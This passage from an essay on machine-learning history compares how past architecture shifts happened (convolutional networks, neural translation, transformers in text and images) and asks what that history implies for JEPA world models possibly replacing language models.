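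A vision transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network after training on 9 million images, but better after training on 90 million or more. After training on about 300 million, the largest vision transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% and 88.5% for the two best convolutional networks. This improvement was small, but in a controlled comparison, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation to perform equally well.

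Vision transformers' advantage over convolutional networks may have come partly from unfair comparisons. Smith and colleagues noticed that many studies compared the transformers with old convolutional designs, and that the best transformers had also used much more computing. They trained a newer convolutional network with about as much computing as a large vision transformer. It scored 90.4%, against the transformer's 90.2%, and they concluded there was no strong evidence that transformers were better in a fair comparison.

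By then vision transformers had replaced convolutional networks in much of the field. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that transformers have the practical advantage of using the same components for both text and images. An architecture can apparently take over because it is convenient, and convenience now favors language models because many tools and products already depend on them.

### Why small experiments mislead

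The size of the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks depends on the amount of computing used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that switching to transformers gave the same improvement as using about seven times as much computing, or as nearly two years of the field's progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that no single number describes the gain.

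Their measure is the factor *f* by which the new architecture reduces the computing needed for a given result. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error falls as $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old architecture and as $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one, where *C* is the computing used in training. The new architecture can then match an old one trained with *C* while using only *C*/*f*, where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

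If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If *a* is 0.07 and *b* is 0.1, the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. Even an architecture that needed four times as much computing as the old one in small runs would then match it at 100 times the scale.

The transformer's advantage grew at close to that rate. It was 7.9 times as efficient as a recurrent network in Gundlach and colleagues' smaller runs and 29 times as efficient in their larger runs. Extrapolating the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017's notable models and 352 times at the scale of 2023's. The 352 figure is for an early version of the transformer.

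Only the first two figures are measurements, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the exponents would change the others considerably. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to scale transformers than recurrent networks, so the true gap may be smaller.

Small experiments can therefore make a good architecture look mediocre, or the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing can stop researchers from discovering methods whose benefits are clear only at larger scales. Nearly all the other changes they tested, such as better activation functions and normalization, appeared to give the same modest benefit at every scale. These benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement from a recurrent network to a modern transformer, but the actual improvement in that test was 7.9-fold.

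Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, in which a convolutional network processed the image before the transformer did. The hybrids did slightly better than pure transformers when trained with little compute, but this advantage disappeared as compute increased.

LeWorldModel tested a very small model, so neither its successes nor its failures are a good guide to how a model a thousand times larger would perform. It would help to compare how world models and language models improve with scale. RoboJEPA provides a scaling law for a world model, but nobody has measured a language-model system in the same way on the same task.

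### How well the pattern holds

| Change | First prototype | First clear win | General adoption | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks in image recognition | 1989 | 2012 | 2013–2014 | Error cut from 26.2% to 16.4% |
| Neural translation | 1987 as a toy, 2013 for real text | 2016 | 2016–2017 | 2.6 BLEU; 60% fewer errors at Google |
| Transformers in text | 2017 | Unclear, with several rivals in 2017 | By 2020 | About 8 to 77 times less computing, depending on scale |
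| Transformers in pictures | 2020 | 2020 | Well under way by 2023 | At most a point of accuracy; 2 to 4 times less computing |

In all four cases, much of the field switched to the new architecture within about three years. The long obscurity often said to precede such switches is less typical. Convolutional networks took 23 years to break through, but transformers succeeded almost at once in both text and images. LeCun published his proposal in 2022, so JEPA's lack of a breakthrough by 2026 is not unusual on the slower timelines but would be on the faster ones.

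Each row also covers only one field, whereas a successor to language models would have to outperform them in most kinds of work. By LeCun's account, neural networks took over speech recognition within eighteen months of the first successful papers, around 2011. Image recognition followed in 2013 and translation in 2016. The three fields took about five years, and each needed its own kind of network and its own research. The transformer went from text to images in three years with hardly any redesign, which suggests that a sufficiently general architecture can spread faster, as Byrnes expects. But neither example meets the two-year limit for suddenly overtaking a predecessor on most tasks.

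This history also makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from today's hybrids. In translation and vision, combinations of the old and new methods did best at first or at small scale, but the new method later did as well or better alone. Systems that put a JEPA inside a language-model robot controller may be an early stage of language models absorbing world models, but we would also expect to see such systems a few years before world models replaced language models.

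The established leaders mostly survived these changes of architecture. In machine translation, the University of Edinburgh built strong phrase-based systems and then the winning neural ones, and Google replaced its own phrase-based translator with a neural one. Three outsiders won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, but Google won it two years later. The transformer is a partial exception, because Google invented it but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

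### Candidates that lost

All four architectures are well known because they succeeded, but other designs did not. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced capsule networks, which were meant to keep better track than convolutional networks of how an object's parts fit together. They did very well on handwritten digits but never became competitive on large photo collections. The convolutional translation system of the same year was fast and worked well, but researchers adopted the transformer instead.

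An observer in late 2017 could therefore have named at least three promising successors, each with good early results and respected researchers behind it, but only one took over. Past winners show what a successful architecture looks like before it takes over, but estimating JEPA's chances would require a list of all the candidates that once looked as promising, and nobody has compiled one.

Unlike most of these earlier changes, JEPA mainly changes what a network learns to predict, so the history of network designs is only a rough guide to how a new training goal would spread. Meta's JEPA encoders are vision transformers, which would make a switch easier because laboratories could keep their chips and much of their software.

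### A faster incumbent

In the two clearest takeovers, the old methods were barely improving when they were overtaken. The best hand-designed entry to the ImageNet contest was slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011, and Edinburgh's syntax-based translator gained only 0.1 BLEU between 2015 and 2016. A gain of 3 points would have brought it to 25.0, ahead of the 2016 neural system.

Language models are improving much faster than hand-designed features were before 2012, and the companies behind them can spend billions of dollars on a single training run. Three people with graphics cards could beat hand-designed features in 2012 partly because nobody was spending that kind of money on improving those features.

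Earlier architectures also competed with their predecessors on narrow, shared tests. Convolutional networks had to name the object in a photo, and neural translators had to translate the same newspaper articles as their rivals. Language models and JEPAs share only a few tests of video and robot control. If world models outperform language models on those first, the history of neural networks suggests that they could still take years to do so in fields such as programming or law.
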